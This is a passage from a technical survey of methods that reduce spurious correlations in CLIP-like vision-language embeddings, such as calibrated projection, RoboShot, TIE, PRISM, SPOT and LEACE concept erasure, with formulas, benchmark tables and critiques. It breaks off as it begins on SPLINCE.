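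The paper also emphasizes the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, this gap was 4.7 points with calibrated projection and 5.7 points with an adapter (a small network added on top of CLIP) trained on labelled data. The gap is a misleading measure here because the adapter scored 83.7% on its worst group, almost 10 points higher than calibrated projection, and its average was higher by a similar amount. Calibrated projection offers a large improvement to someone who has no labelled images.

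### Image retrieval and generation

A text-only edit can also change which images a search returns. Chuang and colleagues searched FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled for gender, race and age, with ten prompts such as "a photo of a smart person". For the top 1,000 images, they computed the maximum skew, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the most over-represented group's share to an even share. The maximum skew is zero when every group has an equal share.

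With ViT-L/14, calibrated projection lowered the average skew for race from 0.768 to 0.461. If the logarithm is natural, that is a fall from about 2.2 times an even share to 1.6 times. The skew for gender hardly changed (0.206 to 0.200), and plain projection raised it to 0.349. With the smaller ViT-B/32, calibrated projection lowered the skew for gender more, from 0.206 to 0.102.

For image generation, the calibration matrix edits the prompt embeddings that go into Stable Diffusion 2.1. It is used without $P_0$ because the aim is to balance the genders and races in the pictures rather than delete the information. A single matrix, computed from 80 professions, was used for every prompt and tested on 20 other professions. For these new professions, the average distance between prompts that differed only in gender fell from 0.54 to 0.16, so the matrix generalized well.

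The pictures changed much less than the text embeddings. On the new professions, the difference in frequency between the more common and the less common gender fell from 0.412 to 0.354 according to a CLIP classifier, and from 0.472 to 0.372 according to human raters. These are reductions of 14% and 21%, compared with 70% in the text embeddings. The edited model still produced no women for "carpenter". Editing the image generator's input can't remove the bias it learned from its own training data.

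### What later tests found

Other researchers have since used calibrated projection as a baseline. The most informative results are in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025), because they also cover medical and satellite images. The medical tests used BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on scientific figures and captions. The table again gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

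| Test set | Model | Unedited | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.4% (68.5%) | 55.0% (69.2%) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.9% (83.7%) | 58.6% (86.3%) |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.4% (80.6%) | 64.8% (84.5%) |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.9% (84.3%) | 77.9% (82.3%) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.4% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 69.7% (81.6%) | 69.1% (76.5%) |
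| Skin lesions (ISIC) | BiomedCLIP | 42.2% (70.2%) | 21.4% (72.5%) |
| COVID-19 X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 44.8% (61.8%) | 44.8% (51.7%) |
| Satellite images, 62 classes | ViT-L/14 | 18.1% (26.0%) | 19.5% (26.1%) |

The gain on Waterbirds persists, and on ResNet-50 calibrated projection beat every other method in the comparison, including Lu and colleagues' method, which moves the image embeddings. On CelebA, the gain persists for only one of the three models. On skin lesion images, where coloured patches appear beside benign lesions, the edit halved worst-group accuracy while average accuracy rose.

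Lu and colleagues attribute the skin-lesion result to editing only the text, which they argue misaligns it with the images. This explanation can't be quite right as stated, since a linear edit to the prompts gives the same dot products as a corresponding edit to the images. The direction itself is a more likely cause. If BiomedCLIP's text encoder represents "colour patch" differently from its image encoder, the edit removes something other than the patch, whether it is applied to the prompts or the images. The prompts' wording could also be a cause, because Lu and colleagues had a chatbot write spurious prompts for datasets that a method's original paper didn't cover.

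The simpler variant of *PRISM* uses the same formula for $P_0$ but uses a language model to list the spurious attributes, and it applies the matrix to both images and text. With ViT-L/14, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.5% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA, where the original plain projection reached 71.1%. Applying $P_0$ to the images as well doesn't change the dot products, so it can't explain the difference. Most of the difference must come from the wording of the prompts, for both the classes and the spurious attributes.

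The full version of *PRISM* learns its matrix from scene descriptions written by a language model. Its training loss pulls together descriptions of the same class in different settings, as calibration does, but also pushes apart descriptions of different classes in the same setting. With descriptions from GPT-4o, *PRISM* reached 84.2% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. Editing can lower the score, however, if the descriptions capture the bias poorly. With descriptions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, *PRISM* scored 58.9% on CelebA, well below the unedited classifier's 72.8%.

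The wording of the class prompts may matter more than the edit. In *SPOT*, Zheng (2026) wrote Waterbirds prompts that name individual bird species and averaged them for each class. With these prompts, unedited ViT-L/14 had a worst-group accuracy of 77.9%, while Chuang and colleagues reached 68.8% after calibration with the generic words "landbird" and "waterbird". Rewriting the class prompts is therefore worth trying before any projection.

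Zheng also reports that calibrated projection lowered average accuracy on BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, that correlate with their backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 63.0% with ViT-L/14 and from 69.9% to 50.6% with ResNet-50. A plausible reason is that the setting is part of what these actions mean, so a prompt for climbing is hard to separate from rock, and one for fishing from water. Even when the named feature is separate from the class, projection can strengthen biases that the prompts don't name, as Gerych and colleagues found.

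### SPOT: filtering prompts by the variance of the images

Projection requires someone to describe the spurious feature. SPOT (Spectral Preconditioning of Text Embeddings) instead uses unlabelled images from the target task and a small labelled validation set. It still edits only the class prompts.

The method computes the covariance matrix of the image embeddings and splits it into eigenvectors $u_j$ with eigenvalues $e_j$. Each eigenvector is a direction in embedding space, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the images along it. SPOT writes every class prompt as a sum of components along these directions, multiplies each component by a factor between 0 and 1, and adds them up again:

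$$w = \sum_j G(e_j)\,(u_j\cdot t)\,u_j$$

Here $t$ is the original prompt and $w$ the edited one. Zheng derives this form from a trade-off similar to the one behind calibration. The edited prompt should stay close to the original along chosen directions and otherwise be as short as possible:

$$\min_w\ \sum_j g(e_j)\,\bigl(u_j\cdot(w-t)\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G(e)=\frac{g(e)}{g(e)+\lambda}$$

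A large weight $g(e_j)$ holds the prompt in place along $u_j$, and a small weight lets it shrink. A simple option is $g(e) = e$, which keeps the high-variance directions and suppresses the rest. But a background can easily be one of the largest sources of variance, so Zheng uses a bell curve on the logarithm of the variance:

$$G(e)=\exp\left(-\frac{(\log(e+\varepsilon)-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

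The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The centre $m$ sets which level of variance passes through, and the width $\sigma$ controls how sharply the filter cuts off on either side. With $\sigma = 1$, a direction whose log variance is 2 above or below the centre keeps 14% of its component.

The filter doesn't refer to the background, so SPOT relies on validation labels to account for it, through a grid search over $m$, $\sigma$ and a margin added to each class score. The filter also treats all directions of equal variance alike, so it can't separate a spurious feature from a useful one with the same variance. For CelebA, Zheng shows that the prompts for blond hair and for "male" are centred at different variance levels. However, the centres for all the attributes in the plot lie within about half a unit of log variance, while each attribute spreads over roughly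 one unit, so the attributes must overlap considerably.

SPOT's performance depends on which labels the validation set includes. The search can maximize worst-group accuracy directly when the spurious feature is labeled, but it maximizes accuracy on the worst class when only class labels are available. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy.

| Test set and model | Unedited | SPOT, group labels | SPOT, class labels only |
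|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 77.9% | 83.1% | 81.7% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 62.7% | 78.8% | 73.7% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 84.4% | 70.0% |

Without group labels, SPOT lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA for both models, even though average accuracy rose to over 90%. Some of the improvement in the other cases may come from the class margins rather than the filter, since moving the threshold between two classes can by itself raise worst-group accuracy.

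On BAR, where calibrated projection had failed, SPOT raised average accuracy from 93.3% to 96.6% with ViT-L/14 and from 69.9% to 82.6% with ResNet-50. The comparison with calibrated projection is less fair on Waterbirds and CelebA, because the scores Zheng lists for it match those in the original paper, which used different class prompts. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, SPOT added 5 points and calibrated projection added 23, but SPOT started from a higher score.

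Zheng also tried SPOT with corrections of the classifier's mistakes, which a user might realistically provide, instead of group labels. With 256 corrections, worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 rose from 41.2% to 67.9% on a CelebA task with four hair colours and from 35.7% to 52.7% on a FairFace task with four racial categories. With only 32 corrections, accuracy still rose to 45.8% on CelebA but fell to 27.7% on FairFace, below that of the unedited model.

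## Moving image embeddings instead of class prompts

Editing the class prompts fixes only the zero-shot classifier built from them. RoboShot, TIE and PRISM instead change the image embeddings, which other classifiers also use. All three still rely on text to describe the spurious feature, and in RoboShot and PRISM a language model writes that text.

### RoboShot: deleting some features, strengthening others

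RoboShot comes from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024). The user gives ChatGPT the class names and asks for two lists, the "biased/spurious differences" between the classes and the "true visual differences". The answers come in pairs, such as "water background" and "land background", or "short beak" and "long beak". Subtracting one text embedding in a pair from the other gives a direction, which is harmful if the difference is spurious and helpful if it is true. A standard matrix decomposition then makes the directions within each group perpendicular to one another.

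For each harmful direction $v$ and then each helpful direction $u$, both of length 1, the image embedding $x$ changes as follows:

$$x \leftarrow x-(x\cdot v)\,v, \qquad x \leftarrow x+(x\cdot u)\,u$$

The first step is orthogonal projection, and the second doubles the component along $u$. Adila and colleagues give an example with imperfect directions. In the two-axis notation used earlier (bird type, then background), a landbird on water has the embedding (−0.3, 0.7) and the waterbird prompt is (0.6, 0.4). The waterbird score is 0.10, so the bird is misclassified as a waterbird. Removing the harmful direction (−0.1, 0.9) changes the embedding to (−0.22, −0.02) and the score to −0.14. Then strengthening the helpful direction (−0.9, 0.1) changes the embedding to (−0.43, 0.00) and the score to −0.26.

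Both steps are linear, so an equivalent edit to the class prompts would give the same zero-shot predictions, as with plain projection. RoboShot's gains over prompt edits must therefore come from the choice of directions and the strengthening step. The deletion would affect a linear probe, but the probe could mostly undo the doubling by halving a weight.

The paper tests each step alone. The table gives worst-group accuracy. ALIGN and AltCLIP are models similar to CLIP. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung.

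| Test set and model | Unedited | Delete only | Strengthen only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 45.2% |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| Waterbirds, AltCLIP | 35.8% | 59.0% | 35.2% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 74.3% | 82.8% | 73.1% | 82.6% |
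| CelebA, ALIGN | 77.2% | 78.0% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| CelebA, AltCLIP | 79.7% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 77.2% |
| Chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 28.9% | 41.8% | 21.8% | 41.6% |

For the CLIP models, deletion accounts for most of the improvement. Strengthening improves the score further on Waterbirds but not on CelebA or the X-rays, where using it alone lowers the score.

The method does worst with ALIGN on Waterbirds, where average accuracy also fell, from 72.0% to 50.9%. Adila and colleagues plotted the directions and found that ALIGN's text encoder barely separates harmful directions from helpful ones, so removing information about the background also removes much of the information about the bird. On CelebA, AltCLIP's average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 86.0%, but its worst-group accuracy fell by 2.5 points, which a user checking only the average would miss.

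Making the directions perpendicular matters when there are many classes, because each pair of classes adds its own directions and many of them overlap. On PACS, which has seven object classes in four visual styles, skipping this step cut ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 33.0%, because the strengthening step kept pushing embeddings in the same direction.

### TIE: subtracting an average

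TIE is the method by Lu and colleagues that outperformed calibrated projection in most of the tests described earlier. It shifts each image embedding by a fixed amount that depends on the image's spurious label. If $v_a$ is the embedding of a prompt for background $a$, rescaled to length 1, TIE replaces the embedding $h$ of an image with that background by

$$h-\lambda_a v_a, \qquad \lambda_a=\text{average of } h\cdot v_a \text{ over images with background } a$$

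TIE subtracts the average component along $v_a$ from each image embedding, so images with the same background keep their positions relative to one another. Projection would instead subtract each image's own component.

The theoretical argument uses a simple model. An embedding has a spurious coordinate centred on $a$, a core coordinate centred on the class $y$, and noise, where $a$ and $y$ are each +1 or −1. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the accuracy on a group with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ depends only on

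$$\frac{y\,(w\cdot\mu)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}}$$

A shift changes the numerator and leaves the denominator alone. Now take the two groups that share background $a$, with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and choose the shift $s$ that maximizes the sum of their accuracies. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w\cdot(\mu_++s)=-\,w\cdot(\mu_-+s)\quad\Rightarrow\quad w\cdot s=-\,w\cdot\frac{\mu_++\mu_-}{2}$$

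The core coordinates of the two groups cancel in the average, leaving only the spurious coordinate $a$. The shift $s=(-a,0,\dots,0)$ therefore solves the equation, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the best shift runs along the spurious vector.

That conclusion is too strong for a single classifier. The equation determines only $w\cdot s$, so any other shift with the same dot product gives the same accuracy. But $(-a,0,\dots,0)$ is the only shift that solves the equation for every $w$ at once, which is a good reason to prefer it when many classifiers share the embedding.

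In a zero-shot classifier, TIE amounts to a separate decision threshold for each background. Chuang and colleagues found that the land prompt is 0.10 more similar to the landbird prompt than to the waterbird prompt, and that the water prompt is 0.04 more similar to the waterbird prompt. With $\lambda_a = 0.24$, a typical similarity between an image and a matching text, TIE would therefore raise the waterbird score relative to the landbird score by about 0.024 for images with land backgrounds and lower it by about 0.010 for images with water backgrounds.

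The theory requires averaging $h\cdot v_a$ within each class and then across classes, which needs class labels. Lu and colleagues use the overall average instead, because a t-test on Waterbirds found no significant difference between the class averages (p = 0.78 for ViT-B and 0.40 for ViT-L). The test doesn't prove the averages are equal, but the estimated shift size was close to the best in the range they tried.

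They also argue that a shift tolerates errors in the direction better than projection does, and their model supports this. Suppose all variances are 1, the classes are equally common, and the classifier gives the core coordinate twice the weight of the spurious one. Worst-group accuracy is then 67% without an edit. With the exact direction, projection raises it to 84% and the shift raises it to 81%. With a direction 27 degrees off, projection leaves it at 67%, while the shift still raises it to 73%.

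### Guessing the background

TIE needs the true background of every test image, which a user rarely has. The variant TIE\* predicts the background by zero-shot classification with the background prompts, then applies the shift for the predicted background. It needs no labels, but it still needs a collection of images to compute the averages.

Lu and colleagues compared the methods on the following test sets. Worst-group accuracy comes first, with average accuracy in brackets.

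| Test set | Model | Unedited | RoboShot | TIE, true labels | TIE\*, guessed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.4% (68.5%) | 54.4% (71.9%) | 71.4% (79.8%) | 61.2% (76.9%) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.9% (83.7%) | 45.2% (64.4%) | 78.8% (84.1%) | 61.6% (79.0%) |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.4% (80.6%) | 26.6% (69.1%) | 53.0% (83.6%) | 34.1% (81.2%) |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.9% (84.3%) | 80.5% (84.8%) | 82.6% (85.1%) | 82.6% (85.1%) |
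| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.4% (81.2%) | 82.6% (85.5%) | 84.6% (86.2%) | 82.0% (84.3%) |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 69.7% (81.6%) | 74.0% (80.9%) | 75.3% (81.7%) | 75.3% (81.7%) |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | BiomedCLIP | 42.2% (70.2%) | 53.3% (59.8%) | 65.9% (69.9%) | 61.1% (71.7%) |
| COVID-19 X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 44.8% (61.8%) | 32.8% (53.1%) | 52.2% (62.5%) | 50.2% (61.1%) |
| Satellite images | ViT-L/14 | 18.1% (26.0%) | 10.9% (19.8%) | 20.2% (26.6%) | 19.8% (26.7%) |

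For a user without labels, the fair comparison is between TIE\* and calibrated projection. TIE\* does clearly better on CelebA and on skin lesions, where calibrated projection reached only 21.4%. On Waterbirds, TIE\* is slightly ahead with the two ViT models but far behind with ResNet-50 (34.1% against 64.8%).

The RoboShot column is less reliable. For both ViT models, its worst-group scores match those in RoboShot's own paper to the decimal, although the unedited scores in the two papers differ by up to 13 points. The RoboShot figures probably come from different class prompts than the rest of the table, so prompt wording may explain part of the gap.

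The difference between TIE and TIE\* on Waterbirds comes from CLIP guessing the background wrong. If CLIP mistakes the background of a waterbird on land for water, the image gets the water shift, which pushes it further towards "landbird". With ViT-B/32, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to recognize the background, and 1,000 images with background labels but no bird labels were enough to nearly match TIE with true labels.

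### PRISM: learning the map from written scenes

*PRISM* relies more on the language model. Given the class prompts, the model lists "potential bias" attributes. In response to a separate request, it writes scene descriptions with slots for a class and an attribute. Filling the slots in every combination produces matched sentences, such as a waterbird in a forest, a waterbird on a lake and a landbird on a lake.

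The simple version described earlier, PRISM-mini, needs only the list of attributes, while the full version learns a matrix $P$ from the scenes. With $z_{a,y}$ as the embedding of a scene with attribute $a$ and class $y$, and leaving out constant factors, the loss is

$$\sum_{\substack{a\neq a'\\ y}}\bigl(1-\langle Pz_{a,y},\,Pz_{a',y}\rangle\bigr)\;+\;\sum_{\substack{y\neq y'\\ a}}\max\bigl(0,\ \langle Pz_{a,y},\,Pz_{a,y'}\rangle-m\bigr)$$

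The first sum pulls the two waterbird scenes together. The second pushes the two lake scenes apart, but only while their similarity exceeds the margin $m$, which worked best at 0.6. Without the second sum, $P$ could minimize the loss by making all scenes alike. Training takes one pass through the descriptions and uses no images.

| Model and test set | Unedited | PRISM-mini | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
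| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 36.4% (89.3%) | 69.5% (92.6%) | 84.2% (93.6%) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% (87.6%) | 82.6% (84.4%) | 84.0% (86.9%) |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 38.3% (92.8%) | 62.0% (91.7%) | 70.2% (91.9%) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.8% (82.4%) | 70.3% (79.2%) | 83.3% (89.0%) |

The learned version has higher worst-group accuracy than the simple version in all four cases, by 1 to 15 points. The simple version made ResNet-50 worse on CelebA, as plain projection did in the original tests by Chuang and colleagues. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the learned version's worst-group accuracy is below the 74.0% that calibrated projection reached with hand-written prompts, but its average accuracy is 13 points higher.

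PRISM's 84.2% and TIE's 78.8% can't be used to rank the two methods, because neither paper tests the other's method and their unedited ViT-L/14 classifiers already differ by 4.5 points on Waterbirds. Different baselines also affect the comparison with RoboShot in *PRISM*. That paper reports a gain of 8.8 points for RoboShot on Waterbirds, while RoboShot's own paper reports a gain of 17.9 points from a lower baseline.

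PRISM also assumes that the bias in the text embeddings mirrors the bias in the image embeddings. To check this, *PRISM* classifies the written scenes zero-shot. Worst-group accuracy was similar, at 33.1% for scenes and 38.3% for images. However, the worst group for scenes scored 87.6% on images, so the two biases only partly match.

### When the named feature is wrong

For two classes with prompt embeddings $w_1$ and $w_0$, let $d = w_1 - w_0$. Projecting a direction $v$ out of an image embedding $x$ changes the difference between the image's two class scores by $-(d\cdot v)(x\cdot v)$, and TIE changes it by $-\lambda_a (d\cdot v_a)$. If the named feature is unrelated to the classes, $d\cdot v$ is close to zero and the difference barely changes. The edit then leaves the unnamed bias in place but does little new harm to that classifier.

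Mislabeling a valid feature of the class as spurious is worse. If a language model lists "webbed feet" as a spurious attribute of waterbirds, $d\cdot v$ is large, and RoboShot deletes evidence that the classifier needs. PRISM would train the map to ignore the same evidence.

Adila and colleagues repeated their tests with three weaker language models, Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA, on four datasets. In five of the twelve cases, RoboShot had lower worst-group accuracy than the unedited classifier. With Flan-T5, for example, accuracy on the worst group in CelebA fell from 72.7% to 68.2%. The figures therefore don't generally support their conclusion that RoboShot still beats the unedited classifier.

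PRISM depends on the language model at least as much. Like the Llama model mentioned earlier, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave a lower result on CelebA than the unedited embeddings (68.3% compared with 72.8%). GPT-4o mini gave 81.6% and the larger reasoning model o1 gave 77.9%, so a more capable model doesn't always supply better attributes.

TIE doesn't need a language model, but someone has to know the spurious feature in advance. For the skin lesions, the prompts were "There exists a color patch" and "There exists no color patch". The wording matters more for TIE\* than for TIE, because TIE\* also uses the prompts to guess labels. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, TIE\* scored 54.0% when the prompts named "fluid" and "ground", 61.6% with "water" and "land", and 65.3% with specific terms such as "lake" and "grassland".

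Lu and colleagues also show a bird photograph with a prominent watermark. After an edit with the water-background prompt, the model still attended to the watermark. With the prompt "A photo with a watermark", its attention moved to the bird. This is only one image, but it suggests that the edit can work on this kind of artifact once someone has named it in a prompt.

### Successors and outside tests

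Hasanebrahimi and colleagues developed TIE further in Density-Aware Translation (DAT), which leaves the embeddings alone and corrects the scores. For each combination of class and background, it keeps a small reference set of labelled images. It then divides the image's similarity $s$ to that group's prompt by a power of a sparsity measure $D$:

$$\tilde s = \frac{s}{(D+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}}$$

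$D$ is about 1 if the image lies among the group's references and larger if it lies outside them, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 83.3% with ViT-L/14 and 75.1% with ResNet-50, compared with 78.8% and 53.0% for TIE. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, it was 78.5%, slightly below the unedited classifier.

These gains require class labels, even in the variant that guesses the background. The Waterbirds reference sets contain 56 images per group, which is every waterbird on land in the training set. The exponent $\lambda$ was 10 there, so a $D$ of 1.1 already divides the score by 2.6. At that setting, the prediction probably depends more on which labelled images the new one resembles than on the prompts. (The paper's comparison also lists RoboShot at 69.6% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50. This looks like a copying error, since the gap printed beside it fits only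 the 26.6% that Lu and colleagues reported.)

*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids naming the feature. For each image, it tries many prompt templates and keeps those with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores. In the first two-axis example, this would work for the waterbird on land, because the scores differ by only 0.16 with the biased prompts and by 0.80 with the background-free prompts. But if the background were strong enough to make the biased prompts score the wrong class far above the right one, the method would select those prompts.

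*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) provides the most useful outside test of RoboShot. On Waterbirds, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 58.0% with CLIP ViT-B/16 and from 50.9% to 54.8% with SigLIP 2. When the task was to classify people's gender against stereotyped backgrounds, the gains were 4.2 and 2.8 points. These gains are much smaller than the 18 to 27 points that the original paper reports for CLIP on Waterbirds.

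Zaazou and Thomas retrain the encoder. They paste each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds, average the embeddings, and train the encoder to output that average for the object on any background. A linear probe on the retrained CLIP encoder reached 92.1% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, up from 61.6%. When every training bird appeared on its usual background, the probe reached 91.8%, compared with 24.5% for a probe on the original encoder. The method needs cut-out objects and access to the encoder's weights. It applies only to features that can be separated from the object in the image, so it wouldn't work for gender in CelebA.

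## Erasing a labelled concept from a shared encoder

The text-guided edits don't guarantee that the spurious feature is gone, but labels for the feature make a guarantee possible. If someone has marked which images contain a ruler, for example, an edit can ensure that no linear classifier trained on the edited embeddings of those images learns to detect the ruler. This method, called concept erasure, suits a shared encoder because the guarantee holds whatever task a later linear probe is for.

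### Linear guardedness

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines a concept as guarded if no classifier of a given type predicts it more accurately than always guessing the most common label. *LEACE* (2023) replaces accuracy with the loss that training minimizes. Under its definition, embeddings linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the log loss of logistic regression.

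Let $x$ be an image's embedding, and let $z$ be 1 if the image contains a ruler and 0 if not. Let $p$ be the share of images with a ruler, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean embeddings with and without one. The embeddings are linearly guarded exactly when $\mu_1 = \mu_0$. This is the same as zero covariance between the concept and every coordinate of the embedding, because

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)=\mathbb{E}[xz]-\mathbb{E}[x]\,\mathbb{E}[z]=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

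If the two groups have the same mean embedding and the loss is convex, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. Convexity means that a predictor's average loss on a group is at least the loss from giving every image the group's average score. Because the predictor is linear, that average is the score of the group's mean embedding, so it is the same for both groups. Guessing that score for every image therefore does at least as well as the predictor.

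Suppose the means differ, and logistic regression starts from the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the weights is then $-\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)$, which isn't zero. A small step along the difference of means therefore lowers the loss, so the embeddings aren't guarded.

Equalizing the mean embeddings of images with and without a ruler also affects classifiers for other tasks, because any linear score, such as a probe's score for melanoma, then has the same average over both groups.

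The loss-based definition is slightly weaker than the one based on accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is −1, −1 and 2 for three images with a ruler and 1, 1 and −2 for three without. Both groups have a mean of zero, so logistic regression gives the coordinate zero weight. But the hand-picked rule "below zero means ruler" classifies four of the six images correctly.

### Iterative nullspace projection and RLACE

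*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the classifier's weights out of the embeddings, and trains another classifier on what remains. It repeats this until new classifiers do no better than guessing. When the concept is binary and the classifier has a single weight vector, each round removes one direction.

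On word vectors, 35 rounds of deletion reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but the method itself probably accounts for much of that number. Pahde and colleagues showed that a classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference between the class means. Deleting the weights' direction therefore leaves part of that difference for the next classifier to use.

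*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proved that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. For linear regression, it is enough to remove the direction given by the covariance between embedding and label, but INLP generally starts with a different direction. On word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the direction between the class means. The projection hid gender about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

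The extra directions add up quickly when a concept has many values. *LEACE* reports a test in which 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from the embeddings of the language model BERT to erase 18 part-of-speech tags. A linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. The paper's own method removed 17 dimensions.

RLACE, the method from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, chooses all the directions together. It sets up a game between a linear predictor with weights $\theta$, which minimizes the loss, and an orthogonal projection $P$ that deletes $k$ directions to maximize it:

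$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_i \ell\bigl(z_i,\ \theta^\top P x_i\bigr)$$

With squared error and centred embeddings, the optimal projection removes the direction of the difference between the class means. Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, so RLACE extends the search to weighted averages of projections and alternates gradient steps between the projection and the classifier. RLACE came close to erasing gender perfectly from BERT embeddings, but LEACE erased it perfectly and was about 100 times faster.

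### LEACE

Guardedness only requires an edit to send the difference of means, $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, to zero. It doesn't determine what happens to the rest of the embedding. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses this freedom to change the embeddings as little as possible. For embeddings centred on their mean, it solves

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}\lVert Px-x\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)=0$$

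The solution first whitens the embedding, which means multiplying it by $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. LEACE then projects out the direction $W\delta$ and multiplies by $W^{-1}$ to undo the whitening. With $\mu$ as the overall mean and $\Pi$ as the orthogonal projection onto $W\delta$, the full formula is

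$$r(x)=x-W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W(x-\mu)$$

(If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

Whitening matters because the deleted component usually correlates with the rest of the embedding, so it can be partly predicted from the rest. Plain projection discards that predictable part. In whitened coordinates the components are uncorrelated, so an orthogonal projection is the best choice, and undoing the whitening restores the predictable part.

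For a yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Up to scale, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the weight vector of a least-squares classifier for the concept. In Pahde and colleagues' terms, LEACE measures the concept with the filter (the classifier weights) and subtracts it along the pattern (the difference of means, $\delta$). Projecting out the difference of means uses the pattern for both steps, while INLP uses the filter for both.

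### The methods on two axes

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a covariance of 0.5 between them. The group means differ only along the first axis:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \delta\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Plain projection deletes the first coordinate, so $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(0,x_2)$. The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1$, which is 1.00.

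For LEACE, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to $(1,-0.5)$, so the amount to subtract from the first coordinate is $x_1-0.5x_2$. This leaves $(0.5x_2,\ x_2)$. The mean squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}(x_1-0.5x_2)^2=1-2(0.5)(0.5)+0.25=0.75$$

The second coordinate has the same mean in both groups, so any multiple of it does too. Both edits therefore satisfy guardedness.

INLP with a least-squares classifier deletes the direction $(1,-0.5)$ in its first round. The group means are still 45% as far apart as they were originally, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes everything that remains.

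| Edit | Result for $(x_1,x_2)$ | Mean squared change | Linearly guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $(0.2x_1+0.4x_2,\ 0.4x_1+0.8x_2)$ | 0.60 | No |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | 2.00 | Yes |
| Plain projection | $(0,\ x_2)$ | 1.00 | Yes |
| LEACE | $(0.5x_2,\ x_2)$ | 0.75 | Yes |

LEACE's smaller change to the embeddings is useful when the classifier stays fixed. Its optimality proof holds for any weighting of the embedding directions, including one that counts only the direction a classifier uses. So for a fixed linear classifier, such as a pair of class prompts, no other linear edit that hides the concept from linear classifiers gives a smaller mean squared change in the scores.

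The difference can be large in a deep network whose later layers stay fixed. *LEACE* reports erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. But LEACE can lengthen embeddings, and at some layers of some models they grew without limit. Mixing in some of the orthogonal projection fixed this without losing guardedness.

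### SPLINCE and retrained probes

LEACE doesn't take the task into account. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint for a task label $y$:

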